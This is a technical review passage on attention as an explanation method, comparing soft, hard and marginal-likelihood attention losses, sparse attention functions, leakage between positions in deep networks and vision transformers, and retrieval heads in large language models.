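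The most direct remedy for position codes is to train the predictor on random selections, as REAL-X does, so that the choice of position carries no information about the label. REAL-X's accuracy on MNIST was 93.8 per cent, but 86.7 per cent when EVAL-X was used to evaluate the same selections. Bai and colleagues likewise trained the later layers with random attention weights, then froze those layers and trained the attention. In the model that summed the weighted words, the share of attention on the four meaningless tokens fell to 6.9 per cent in positive reviews and 20.6 per cent in negative ones. Bai and colleagues warn that this method can work poorly when the input has many features, because most random selections are useless.

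Sparse attention functions, which can set weights to exactly zero, are another option, but their results have been mixed. Haab and colleagues instead combined the attention of 20 models. On the basic MIL task with bags of real cells, this reduced the share of poor explanations from 6.0 per cent to zero. On a harder task with random numbers, where a positive bag had to contain two kinds of instance, the share fell from 69.3 to 32.0 per cent with models of the same design, and to 15.3 per cent with models of different designs. Combining models averages out errors that vary with the random starting point, but it cannot correct errors that all the models share.

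## Effects of the training loss and the attention function

Once an FCAM can classify a blend of segments, it gains little from better attention. Researchers have therefore tried changing the loss so that the classification network no longer trains on a blend, or replacing softmax with a function that sets some weights to exactly zero.

### Three losses and what they average

Vashisht and Ramaswamy compare three losses for the same pair of networks. If p_y(x) is the probability that the classification network gives the true class y when its input is x, the losses for one mosaic are:

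- **Soft attention:** −log p_y(α_1x_1 + … + α_mx_m)
- **Latent-variable marginal likelihood:** −log(α_1p_y(x_1) + … + α_mp_y(x_m))
- **Hard attention:** −(α_1 log p_y(x_1) + … + α_m log p_y(x_m))

Soft attention, the standard FCAM of the earlier sections, averages the segments and classifies the result once. The other two losses classify every segment separately. Marginal likelihood averages the resulting probabilities and then takes the logarithm, while hard attention takes the logarithm for each segment and then averages the losses.

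Suppose a mosaic contains a photograph of a plane with a weight of 0.6 and four background photographs with weights of 0.1 each. The classification network gives the class "plane" a probability of 0.9 for the plane photograph and 1/3 for each background photograph. The weighted average probability is 0.673, so the marginal likelihood loss is 0.40. The hard attention loss is 0.50. These numbers do not determine the soft attention loss, which depends on the network's output for a blend of all five photographs.

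Marginal likelihood is the natural choice in statistics because it matches how SDC data arise. One hidden position determines the label, and the loss sums the probabilities over all the positions it could be. The hard loss is an upper bound on the marginal likelihood loss by Jensen's inequality, and researchers usually justify hard attention on this basis. They usually justify soft attention as an approximation to the same loss.

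How a model labels a new mosaic also depends on its training loss. Soft attention classifies the blend of segments, marginal likelihood averages the segments' class probabilities, and hard attention classifies only the segment with the highest weight.

The three losses would be equal if one segment had all the weight. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) points out that softmax weights are never exactly 0 or 1 unless some positions are masked or there is only one position, so softmax cannot otherwise give one segment all the weight. Before training, the weights are all close to 1/m, the values farthest from this case.

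Soft attention is popular partly because it takes less computation. It runs the classification network once per mosaic, while the other two run it once per segment. The extra computation becomes prohibitive when there are several hidden positions. A five-word caption for a picture with 196 patches has 196⁵ possible combinations, or about 290 billion. Hard attention can avoid evaluating them all by sampling segments at random according to their weights, but this makes training noisier.

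### Holding the focus fixed

In the earlier experiment, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the foreground weight at α and trained only the classification network. The training loss could fall almost to zero with soft attention, but it levelled off above zero with the other two losses for every α below 1.

The reason is that the other two losses ask the classification network to label background segments. A frog appears equally often with all three labels, so the best it can do for a frog is to give each class a probability of 1/3. Even if it labels every foreground perfectly, the expected losses with k equally common classes cannot fall below these values:

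- marginal likelihood: −log(α + (1 − α)/k)
- hard attention: (1 − α) log k

With three classes and α = 0.5, the minimum loss is 0.41 for marginal likelihood and 0.55 for hard attention. With α = 0.9, the minimums are 0.07 and 0.11. Only moving weight to the foreground can remove this remaining loss. Soft attention has no such minimum, because the network labels a blend that contains some plane, never a frog alone. It can become arbitrarily confident if the blends of different classes are distinguishable.

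A sign error in the paper could confuse anyone who tries to reproduce this. In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's published version, as in the preprint, the fixed-focus formula for hard attention has a plus sign before the background term. It should read

L = −α log p_y(x_i*) − ((1 − α)/(m − 1)) · (sum of log p_y(x_j) over the background segments)

With the plus sign, the network could lower the loss without limit by giving the true class a tiny probability on every background segment. The same paper's general formula for hard attention has the correct sign.

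The hard attention and marginal likelihood losses penalise attention that is equally diffuse in every class, but a model can still get a low loss by treating one class as background. Vashisht and Ramaswamy infer that a low loss requires the model's focus to clearly favour one segment. This is too strong, because the minimum values assume that the foreground has the same weight in every class. The example from the previous section with segments of +1, −1 and 0 breaks this assumption. In class B mosaics, the focus function f(x) = 10x splits the weight between the two zeros. A classification network that answers A for +1 and B for everything else is then right about the segments that have nearly all the weight. If it is confident enough, its hard attention loss is below 0.0005, although FT is 50 per cent.

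### A case with an exact solution

Vashisht and Ramaswamy can follow both networks through training in the simplified setting from the previous section, which they call the linear orthogonal setting. Each class has one foreground vector, at right angles to the others and to the background. The background segments must average to zero, and the proofs assume that every foreground vector has length 1.

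Both networks are linear. The focus network scores a segment by multiplying it by a vector u, and the classification network has one vector w_c for each class c. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited data.

The first theorem covers a fixed foreground weight α. If the classification network starts at zero, each w_c always points in the same direction, from the average of the foreground vectors towards the vector of its own class. Only its length μ changes, and the loss determines how fast. Under soft attention and hard attention, μ grows at these rates:

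- soft attention: α/(e^(αμ) + k − 1)
- hard attention: α/(e^μ + k − 1)

When α is small, e^(αμ) grows slowly, so the classification network keeps improving for much longer under soft attention. For marginal likelihood, the rate is the hard attention rate multiplied by β/(αβ + (1 − α)/k), where β = e^μ/(e^μ + k − 1) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class for a pure foreground segment.

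In the second theorem, both networks start at zero and train together. The directions again stay the same, and u is always ν times the sum of the foreground vectors. Every background segment has a score of zero and every foreground segment a score of ν, so the foreground weight is α = e^ν/(e^ν + m − 1). The fixed-focus arrangement, which looks artificial, therefore arises on its own in this setting.

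For all three losses, the growth rate of ν can be written as

dν/dt = (α(1 − α)/k) · B

B is how fast the loss falls as the foreground weight rises, with the classification network held fixed. Vashisht and Ramaswamy call this the "focus improvement incentive". The table gives the formula for B and the resulting growth rates for 20 classes and μ = 6, where β = 0.955.

| Loss | B | Rate at α = 0.05 | Rate at α = 0.5 | Rate at α = 0.95 |
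|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | μ(k − 1)/(e^(αμ) + k − 1) | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.0009 |
| Hard attention | log(kβ) | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| Marginal likelihood | (β − 1/k)/(αβ + (1 − α)/k) | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.0024 |

The factor α(1 − α) is the same at 0.05 and 0.95, so any difference between those two columns comes from B. For soft attention, B drops from 5.6 at α = 0.05 to 0.36 at α = 0.95, because a classification network that already handles the blend gains little from a purer blend. For hard attention, B stays at 2.9 because it does not depend on α. Soft attention is almost twice as fast as hard attention at 0.05, and hard attention is about eight times as fast as soft attention at 0.95. The two are equally fast at a foreground weight of about 0.5.

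These rates are for the same μ under each loss, but during training μ also grows at different speeds depending on the loss. In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's simulations, marginal likelihood converged faster than the other two, and hard attention reached a larger ν.

All three losses lead to the same ideal solution in this setting, apart from its scale, so soft attention does get to the right segment, but the theorems show that it does so slowly. The equations imply that, late in training, the weight left on the background shrinks in proportion to 1/t under hard attention and marginal likelihood, where t is the training time, but only in proportion to 1/(log t)² under soft attention. Any realistic training run with soft attention would stop long before that weight became negligible.

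### Soft training followed by hard

The growth rates suggest starting with soft attention, while the foreground weight is low, and then switching to hard attention, an approach Vashisht and Ramaswamy call the hybrid method. In the first stage, the focus network learns roughly where the foreground is. In the second, the classification network has to classify single segments, so any weight left on the background increases the loss.

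An earlier captioning model also mixed the two, but chose one at random in each pass through the training data. The order matters in the hybrid method because hard attention is weak at the start. If every segment of a mosaic has a weight of 1/20, only a twentieth of the hard loss comes from a segment related to the label.

The table gives SAIF and accuracy, in per cent, for the soft, hard, hybrid and marginal likelihood versions, all trained for the same compute time on mosaics of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs.

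| Dataset and segments | Measure | Soft | Hard | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 | SAIF | 37.1 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 62.0 |
| | Accuracy | 75.3 | 63.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | SAIF | 23.8 | 1.9 | 38.2 | 47.2 |
| | Accuracy | 65.2 | 42.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 | SAIF | 79.2 | 13.6 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| | Accuracy | 83.2 | 46.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | SAIF | 67.0 | 1.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
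| | Accuracy | 72.2 | 8.2 | 71.0 | 69.0 |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory well. With five segments, the hybrid method raises SAIF by 22 points over soft attention and slightly improves accuracy, getting most of the benefit of marginal likelihood. With twenty segments, it raises SAIF by 14 points, but marginal likelihood scores another 9 points higher.

The soft and hard models have almost the same SAIF on five-segment mosaics, but for different reasons. The focus-prediction heat maps show that soft attention produces confident labels but often gives the foreground a middling weight. With hard attention, the foreground weight is usually either above 0.8 or below 0.2, and the labels are less confident. Vashisht and Ramaswamy attribute this split to the slow start of hard attention, saying that the focus tends either to stay near its initial value or to move all the way to the foreground.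 Training with marginal likelihood produces both a confident focus and confident labels.

The case for abandoning soft attention is much weaker on CIFAR-100. With twenty segments, soft attention has the highest SAIF and accuracy, although it leads in SAIF by only 0.2 points. With five segments, it beats marginal likelihood on both measures. The hybrid method's reported SAIF with five segments, 83.2 per cent, is inconsistent with its reported accuracy of 80.0 per cent. SAIF cannot exceed accuracy, because a score above 0.8 for the true class makes the prediction correct. If the accuracy is right, the hybrid method raised SAIF from 79.2 per cent to at most 80.0 and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

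Soft attention may do better on CIFAR-100 because there are more classes. In the linear orthogonal setting with μ = 6 and α = 0.95, hard attention improves the focus 27 times as fast as soft attention with three classes, but only 8 times as fast with twenty. The CIFAR-100 models also had more training mosaics, which makes memorising blends harder, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

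The ranking on CIFAR-10 agrees with older results on natural data. In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained German-to-English translation models with all three losses. Marginal likelihood had a perplexity of 6.34, soft attention 7.17 and hard attention 7.37. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the correct next word, so lower is better. The losses ranked in the same order at answering questions about pictures. Hard attention did worse even when the researchers computed its loss exactly instead of sampling, so sampling noise was not the main cause.

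Deng and colleagues also measured the entropy of the attention in translation, which was 1.24 for soft attention, 0.82 for marginal likelihood and 0.05 for hard attention. Hard attention was the most concentrated, although it was the least accurate. They did not score the attention against a known alignment, so these values do not show which model attended to the right words.

Their method, variational attention, is another way to get close to marginal likelihood. During training, a second network uses both the input and the correct output to predict where the attention should go, and the main attention network is trained to match that prediction. This reached a perplexity of 6.17 with one sampled position per step. The method still depended on soft attention, whose score served as a baseline to reduce sampling noise. Deng and colleagues could not train the model adequately without a baseline.

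### Attention functions that can output zero

Changing the attention function is simpler, because the loss and the blend stay the same. Sparsemax, the best-known alternative to softmax, subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

α_i = max(0, s_i − τ)

The threshold is the number that makes the weights sum to one. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) gives a short algorithm for finding it by sorting the scores. For the review "a dreadful film", with scores of 0, 2 and 1, the threshold is 1, so "dreadful" gets all the weight, compared with 0.665 under softmax. If the score of "film" were 1.4, the threshold would be 1.2 and the weights would be 0, 0.8 and 0.2.

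Sparsemax gives the top segment all the weight as soon as its score is 1 higher than the next. In a mosaic of nine segments where the other eight have equal scores, softmax gives a segment with a lead of 1 a weight of only 0.25. However, a segment well below sparsemax's threshold has no influence on the blend, even if its score changes slightly. If that segment is the foreground, the mosaic provides no training signal to raise its score.

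Softmax and sparsemax belong to the entmax family, which *The Explanation Game* (2020) uses to study explanations of text classifiers. Setting the family's single parameter to 1 gives softmax, setting it to 2 gives sparsemax, and any value above 1 can produce exact zeros.

Spherical softmax squares the scores before dividing by their sum:

α_i = s_i² / (s_1² + … + s_m²)

Spherical softmax gives the words in "a dreadful film" weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Because it squares the scores, a score of −10 counts as much as a score of 10. This would fix the example with segments of +1, −1 and 0, where f(x) = 10x gives class B foregrounds a score of −10. Softmax reduces their weight almost to zero, but spherical softmax gives them a weight of 1. Squaring would do harm if the background segments had large negative scores.

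Pandey and colleagues compared softmax, softmax with an entropy penalty, sparsemax, spherical softmax and hard attention on CIFAR-SDC and on their synthetic mosaics of points in a plane. Both datasets have nine segments and three classes. The table gives results in per cent. "Hidden" is the variant that averages a hidden layer's output instead of the raw segments.

| Attention | CIFAR-SDC accuracy | CIFAR-SDC FT | CIFAR-SDC FT, hidden | Synthetic FT | Synthetic FT, hidden |
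|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 86.2 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 87.9 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 85.5 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 71.8 | 89.1 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 86.5 | 12.1 | 10.6 |

Sparsemax raised FT on CIFAR-SDC by almost 12 points at a similar accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer it. The other three settings showed no such gain. Sparsemax did no better than softmax on the synthetic mosaics and slightly worse on CIFAR-SDC with hidden features. Averaging hidden features improved softmax by 6 points on CIFAR-SDC and 9 on the synthetic data.

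The gains do not seem to come from concentrated attention. Sparsemax and spherical softmax had nearly the same FT with raw photographs, but their average entropies were 0.49 and 1.06, compared with 1.03 for ordinary softmax. With hidden features, spherical softmax had the highest FT on CIFAR-SDC and the most diffuse attention of any method. Spherical softmax ignores the sign of a score, so a focus network that gives one class large negative scores would still send attention to that class. This may matter more than the function's sparsity, but Pandey and colleagues did not test it.

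The CIFAR-SDC figures are averages of three training runs (two for the entropy penalty with raw photographs), without a measure of spread. That is enough evidence to take a gain of 12 points seriously, but not to rank methods that differ by one or two points.

Evidence from text classifiers is less favourable to sparse attention. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on film reviews and newsgroup posts and varied how sparse the attention was. On IMDB reviews, sparser attention agreed less with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. In these networks, as in the BiLSTMs described earlier, each vector that receives an attention weight already mixes information from many words, so a single non-zero weight does not identify a single word.

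Meister and colleagues also report that importance is spread more evenly across words as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they print have the opposite sign from what this would imply. They acknowledge that *The Explanation Game* found sparse attention helpful under its own measure of explanation quality. As in the 2019 dispute, neither side had a record of which words the models used.

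### Why the verdicts on hard attention differ

Pandey and colleagues conclude that hard attention is not a good candidate for most practical applications. A year later Vashisht and Ramaswamy, who also co-wrote the first paper, recommended a method that uses hard attention as its second stage.

The first verdict rests mainly on the synthetic data, where FT was 12 per cent. As described earlier, that figure does not fit the reported accuracy of 97 per cent. The version with hidden features has the same problem, with an accuracy of 84.9 per cent and an FT of 10.6 per cent. Both FT values are close to one in nine, which a mix-up in the recorded foreground positions would produce, though there could be another cause. Until someone repeats the experiment, these results are weak evidence against hard attention.

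On CIFAR-SDC, the same paper found that hard attention located the foreground better than softmax, with an FT of 87.6 against 79.8 per cent, but was 3 points less accurate. With hidden features, hard attention had about the same FT as softmax, but its accuracy fell to 74.5 per cent. This suggests a trade-off between localisation and accuracy more than a failure of hard attention.

The second paper shows hard attention doing much worse by itself, with an accuracy of 63.3 per cent on mosaics of only five photographs. Several differences could contribute:

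- The models had 10,000 training mosaics instead of 30,000, and three convolutional layers in each network instead of six.
- The researchers used a different training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam.
- All methods had equal compute time, and hard attention needs about m times as much work as soft attention to train the classification network on one mosaic.

The slow start of hard attention is a more likely cause than compute time, which cannot be the whole explanation because marginal likelihood also classifies every segment and had the best results on CIFAR-10. The slow start would also explain why the results were so poor with twenty segments, where the initial foreground weight is only 0.05.

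The papers also use different measures, FT in the first and the stricter SAIF in the second. SAIF lowers soft attention's scores more than hard attention's, because soft attention often gives the foreground only moderate weight. A developer who needs only the brightest segment of a heatmap to be correct may therefore see little benefit from a hard second stage, even if it raises SAIF substantially.

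Together, the two papers support using hard attention to sharpen a focus that is already roughly right, at least on CIFAR-10. They do not support training with it from the start, except perhaps with plenty of data and a larger network. All these results come from one research group and from small convolutional networks on 32 × 32 pixel photographs.

### Several attention heads

No replication of either comparison seems to have been published since 2024. The closest newer work, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), is theoretical. It analyses simulated sequences in which one token, at a random hidden position, contains a planted signal and the others contain only noise. The model has to reproduce that token, and its output is the average of several softmax attention heads.

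In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part that flips sign from one sequence to the next. A head with a linear score can follow the flipping part in only one of its two directions, much as a linear focus network can miss one class of foreground. With two heads, each can follow one direction. During training, all the heads first align quickly with the constant part. They separate to follow different directions later, after a time that grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

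Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax is generally not the best choice with several heads. Each head's weights must sum to one, so a head that doesn't distinguish between the tokens still adds noise to the average. Suppose one head gives three tokens scores of 5, 0 and 0, and another gives them all 0. The first head puts 0.987 of its weight on the first token and the second puts a third there, so the average weight on that token is 0.66.

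Their alternative, Bayes-softmax, divides by a total over all the heads, so a head with low scores contributes little. In the same example it gives the first token a weight of 0.97. Softmax-1, an existing variant, adds an extra term to each head's denominator, so the head's total weight can fall below one. Bayes-softmax achieves the lowest possible error in this model. The result concerns squared error in reproducing a token, not classification, so it does not test the rankings on CIFAR mosaics. But it shows that softmax can give too little weight to a planted token even when one head detects it.

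## Attention inside deep networks that mix positions

An FCAM scores each segment separately, so a weight on the sixth photograph in a mosaic applies to that photograph alone. But the layers of most text models and vision transformers combine information from many positions, and the attention weights in a heatmap often come from a later layer. By then the vector at one word also carries information about other words, so the model can use a planted signal while attending to a different position.

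Suppose the label of a four-word review depends only on the article, so "the beer tasted fine" is positive and "a beer tasted fine" is negative. The signal at each word is +1 for "the", −1 for "a" and 0 for any other word. An early layer then replaces each number with half its own value plus half the average of all four.

| | Article | beer | tasted | fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", before mixing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
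| "the", after mixing | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| "a", after mixing | −0.625 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

If the model gives "fine" all the attention, the classifier receives 0.125 or −0.125 and can determine the label from the sign. Accuracy is 100 per cent and the article gets no attention, but changing the article reverses the answer. Unlike the simple models with wrong focus, which could classify some mosaics without the foreground, this model needs the foreground in every review but gets its information from another position.

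The heatmap correctly shows which vector the classifier used, but a person who sees "fine" highlighted will wrongly conclude that the word mattered.

### Articles as the only cue

The beer-review test of Zhou and colleagues used a model of this kind, applying attention weights to the output of a BiLSTM that produced 400 numbers for each word. The 12,000 reviews came from the website BeerAdvocate, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 for the final test. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so only the choice between "the" and "a" predicted them.

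The model was more than 97 per cent accurate, so it must have used the articles, but they received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Zhou and colleagues then trained the model ten more times. Over all 11 runs, the articles received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. That average is about 1.3 times what equal weights would give. In individual reviews, the articles either did not stand out or stood out only from the words next to them.

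A second experiment added misleading articles. Zhou and colleagues split each review in the middle and made the articles in only one half depend on the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to "a" or all to "the" at random. The table gives the average percentage of attention over 11 runs, with the percentage of words in brackets.

| Where the cue was | Informative articles | Misleading articles | Other words |
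|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3 (7.9) | None | 89.7 (92.1) |
| First half | 15.9 (4.1) | 5.9 (3.8) | 78.2 (92.1) |
| Second half | 12.0 (3.8) | 12.6 (4.1) | 75.4 (92.1) |

All these models were again more than 97 per cent accurate, but their attention varied widely. In the first model trained with the cue in the first half, attention went almost entirely to the informative articles, but this did not happen in the other runs. The standard deviation across runs was 25.7 points, about what one run at 95 per cent and ten runs at 8 per cent would produce. A developer who had trained only the first model could have concluded that attention worked perfectly.

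When the cue was in the second half, both kinds of article received a share of attention about three times their share of the words. Attention favoured articles in general but did not distinguish those that mattered from the rest.

### Is mixing the cause?

The BiLSTM is a likely reason for these results, since it can carry the difference between "the" and "a" to any other word, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this by training the same model without it. Alternatively, the classifier may have needed little help from attention. Even with equal weights and no mixing, the vector for "the" or "a" would make up almost 8 per cent of the average, which may be enough for a classifier to tell the two cases apart. A model trained on the same reviews but processing each word separately would help decide between these explanations.

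There is some indirect evidence for mixing. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement between attention and gradients in a network that processed words separately than in a BiLSTM. Zhou and colleagues also had better results with select-then-classify rationale models, where an article that the selector leaves out cannot reach the classifier through its neighbours.

They trained the selector in two ways, using reinforcement learning and a continuous approximation to the choice of words. They gave both a rough target for the share of words to select, from 7 to 15 per cent. Only one of the ten models fell well short of the best possible scores. It tended to pick the first few words of a review, although it still included some articles.

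When Zhou and colleagues added misleading articles, the rationale models still selected almost only articles, but they missed some informative ones and picked misleading ones instead, especially after reinforcement learning. This is arguably worse than selecting an ordinary word, because a reader would think that the misleading articles had influenced the label. The rationale models' better results also do not prove that mixing caused the attention model's failure, because rationale models, unlike the attention model, must keep their selection short.

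### Leakage between parts of an object

Vision transformers cut an image into patches, and each layer updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches. Many models built on them give a body part as the reason for a prediction, for example the beak for "has a black bill". This explanation makes sense only if the vector for the beak mainly describes the beak. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2026) measures how far this is true for photographs of birds and faces.

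They used an existing model to divide each bird or face into parts, and matched the parts of the birds to annotated points such as the crown and the left wing. For each part they then computed a vector in two ways:

- **Late masking:** the network processes the whole image, and the vector is the average of the patches inside the part.
- **Early masking:** the researchers block attention between parts in every layer, so the vector can depend only on patches inside the part.

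A linear classifier then predicted attributes, such as wing colour or whether a person is smiling, from the vector of a single part. Part specificity is the classifier's score with the correct part minus its score with the other parts, averaged over the annotated parts. The score is mean average precision, which is at most 1 and measures how well the classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it.

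| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the wrong part of a face predicted an attribute almost as well as the right part. With early masking, the right part predicted it much better than the others, so most of the similarity under late masking came from leakage inside the network. Low specificity alone would not have shown this, because one part can help to predict another's attributes without any leakage. For example, a bird's head and wings often have similar colours, which probably explains why early masking raised specificity less for birds.

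Across the seven networks that Aniraj and colleagues tested with both kinds of masking, the average rose from 0.027 to 0.056 for birds and from 0.036 to 0.260 for faces. These increases are about twofold and sevenfold, somewhat less than the roughly threefold and tenfold they describe.

The chest X-ray evaluation used radiologists' outlines to measure how often the part with the most confident prediction overlapped the outlined disease. A network trained on X-rays reached 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking.

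### Separating the parts in a second stage

To prevent leakage, Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage model. The first stage finds the parts. The second processes each part separately, with attention confined to its own patches, and predicts the attributes. In the best version, the parts have sharp boundaries when the model makes a prediction, but training treats them as soft so that it can still expand a part that is too small.

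Part specificity rose from 0.035 to 0.056 for birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 for faces, compared with a model that had only the first stage. On the X-rays, the overlap measure rose from 0.58 to 0.76. Some of the X-ray gain may come from larger parts, because any overlap with the radiologists' outline counts as success. The best version found parts that covered both lungs, whereas the others often covered only the left one. A version with soft boundaries throughout, which let some information through, scored 0.28.

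The separation slows the model and lowers its scores. The two-stage model processed 143 images per second instead of 310. Using only the second stage lowered mean average precision on faces from 72.0 to 63.5 per cent and AUC on X-rays from 87.6 to 81.0 per cent, though the score on birds fell by only half a point. Adding the predictions of both stages gave higher scores than the original model on all three datasets, including 88.4 per cent on X-rays. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users do not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the first stage still mixes parts, so the guarantee of separation does not apply to the combined prediction.

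These tests use annotated parts rather than planted signals. They show that the vector for the head contains information about the wings, but not that a particular classifier uses it there. A planted version could paint a patch of random colour on each bird's wing. Nothing else in the photograph would predict that colour, so any success at predicting it from the head's vector would be due to leakage.

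### Sentences planted in long documents

Large language models have many layers that mix positions, and hundreds or thousands of attention heads. Researchers often test them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they plant a sentence in a long document and ask a question that only this sentence answers. Unlike the models trained on mosaics, the language model has already finished training, so researchers can examine which of its heads attend to the planted sentence.

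Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy the sentence into the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They counted a token as copied by a head if it appeared in the planted sentence and the head's highest attention weight fell on that same token there. The head's retrieval score is

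retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the planted sentence and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copies. If a head copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence, it scores 0.9.

They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence at ten depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified, and between 45 and 73 per cent scored zero. An average over all heads could therefore miss the planted sentence even when a few heads attend to it closely.

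Wu and colleagues then disabled heads to test whether the models needed them. Every model scored below 50 on the test without its 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total. Disabling random heads lowered scores much less. In one example, the planted sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With its retrieval heads disabled, the model fluently recommended going to the beach instead. Disabling retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score on questions about real news articles by up to 23.1 per cent.

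### Different tests find different heads

Later work confirmed that small groups of heads matter, but did not confirm that the original score finds the best ones. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by their attention mass (total attention weight) from the question to the relevant passages, using 70 examples from a more natural question-answering task. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the top 32 heads on their list caused almost complete failure on the planted-sentence test. Disabling the top 32 by the original score did much less damage, even though those heads had been chosen using that test. The two lists shared only eight heads.

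Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found that retrieval heads made up 4 to 9 per cent of all heads in each of four language models. In OLMo-2, disabling all 87 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram also compared two ways of detecting the heads, one based on where a head's highest weight fell and the other on attention from the written answer back to the planted sentence. Of the heads selected by at least one method, only 47 per cent in OLMo-2 and 22 per cent in Qwen2.5 were selected by both.

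If heads share the work, two rather different lists of heads can both pass the disabling test, because removing enough heads breaks the process. Passing the test shows that the group matters, but it does not confirm the role of each head in it.

The heads that do the copying also change during an answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criterion to each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met it at any one step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. Disabling the heads active at each step did more damage than disabling the same number from a fixed list. This comparison favours the changing list, because Lin and colleagues first ran the model to see which heads were copying the next token and then disabled exactly those. Still, a heatmap from one fixed head may highlight the planted sentence for one word of the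 answer but not for the next.

### Where a head looks and what it adds

Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what the head does with that information. This matters when the answer is not a copy of the planted words. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and pass on information that makes the model answer "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower.

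Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore multiplied each attention weight by the effect of the information that comes with it:

contribution of position j = α_j · c_j

Here c_j measures how strongly the head's output from position j, before weighting, raises the score of the correct answer. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the score of the answer "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3. They ranked heads by the contribution from the planted sentence minus the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

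They tested this on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the model has to infer the answer from the planted sentence. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with that of the correct one and has a maximum of 1. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the method of Wu and colleagues lowered it to 0.292.

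Part of this gain came from comparing the planted sentence with the rest of the text. When Gema and colleagues kept that comparison but used attention weights alone, disabling 50 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B, ROUGE-L fell to 0.346 with attention alone and to 0.077 with the full method. The two methods did about equally well in two other models, and in Gemma-3-27B attention alone found the more important heads. Attention mass therefore helps identify important heads in some models, but less reliably than the full contribution.

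As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that made similarly large contributions from text outside the planted sentence, and performance stayed near its original level. This addresses the possible objection that disabling the selected heads must lower the correct answer's score because the method selects heads that raise it.

### Attention mass and causal effect

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) compared attention mass with causal effect for every head in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options in a single pass, without writing any text. Each option has a name and a description, such as "billing" and a sentence about which requests belong there. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score at that marker.

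To test whether the model follows an option's name or its description, the researchers moved every name to the next option's description. A language model wrote and labelled all 951 synthetic questions, which covered customer service departments, text topics, hardware failures and sentiment. A version of Laya that the researchers had trained further chose the option with the correct name in 58.8 per cent of the altered questions, even though that option now had the wrong description.

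That version has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads. For each head, Khan and colleagues measured two quantities:

- **Attention mass:** the weight that the head puts on an option's name when it updates that option's marker.
- **Causal effect:** how much the lead of the option with the correct name over the option with the correct description shrinks when the head's average output replaces its actual output. They measured this on 80 altered questions about departments and topics.

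How strongly a head attended to the name had almost no rank correlation with how much the head mattered (0.01, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.11).

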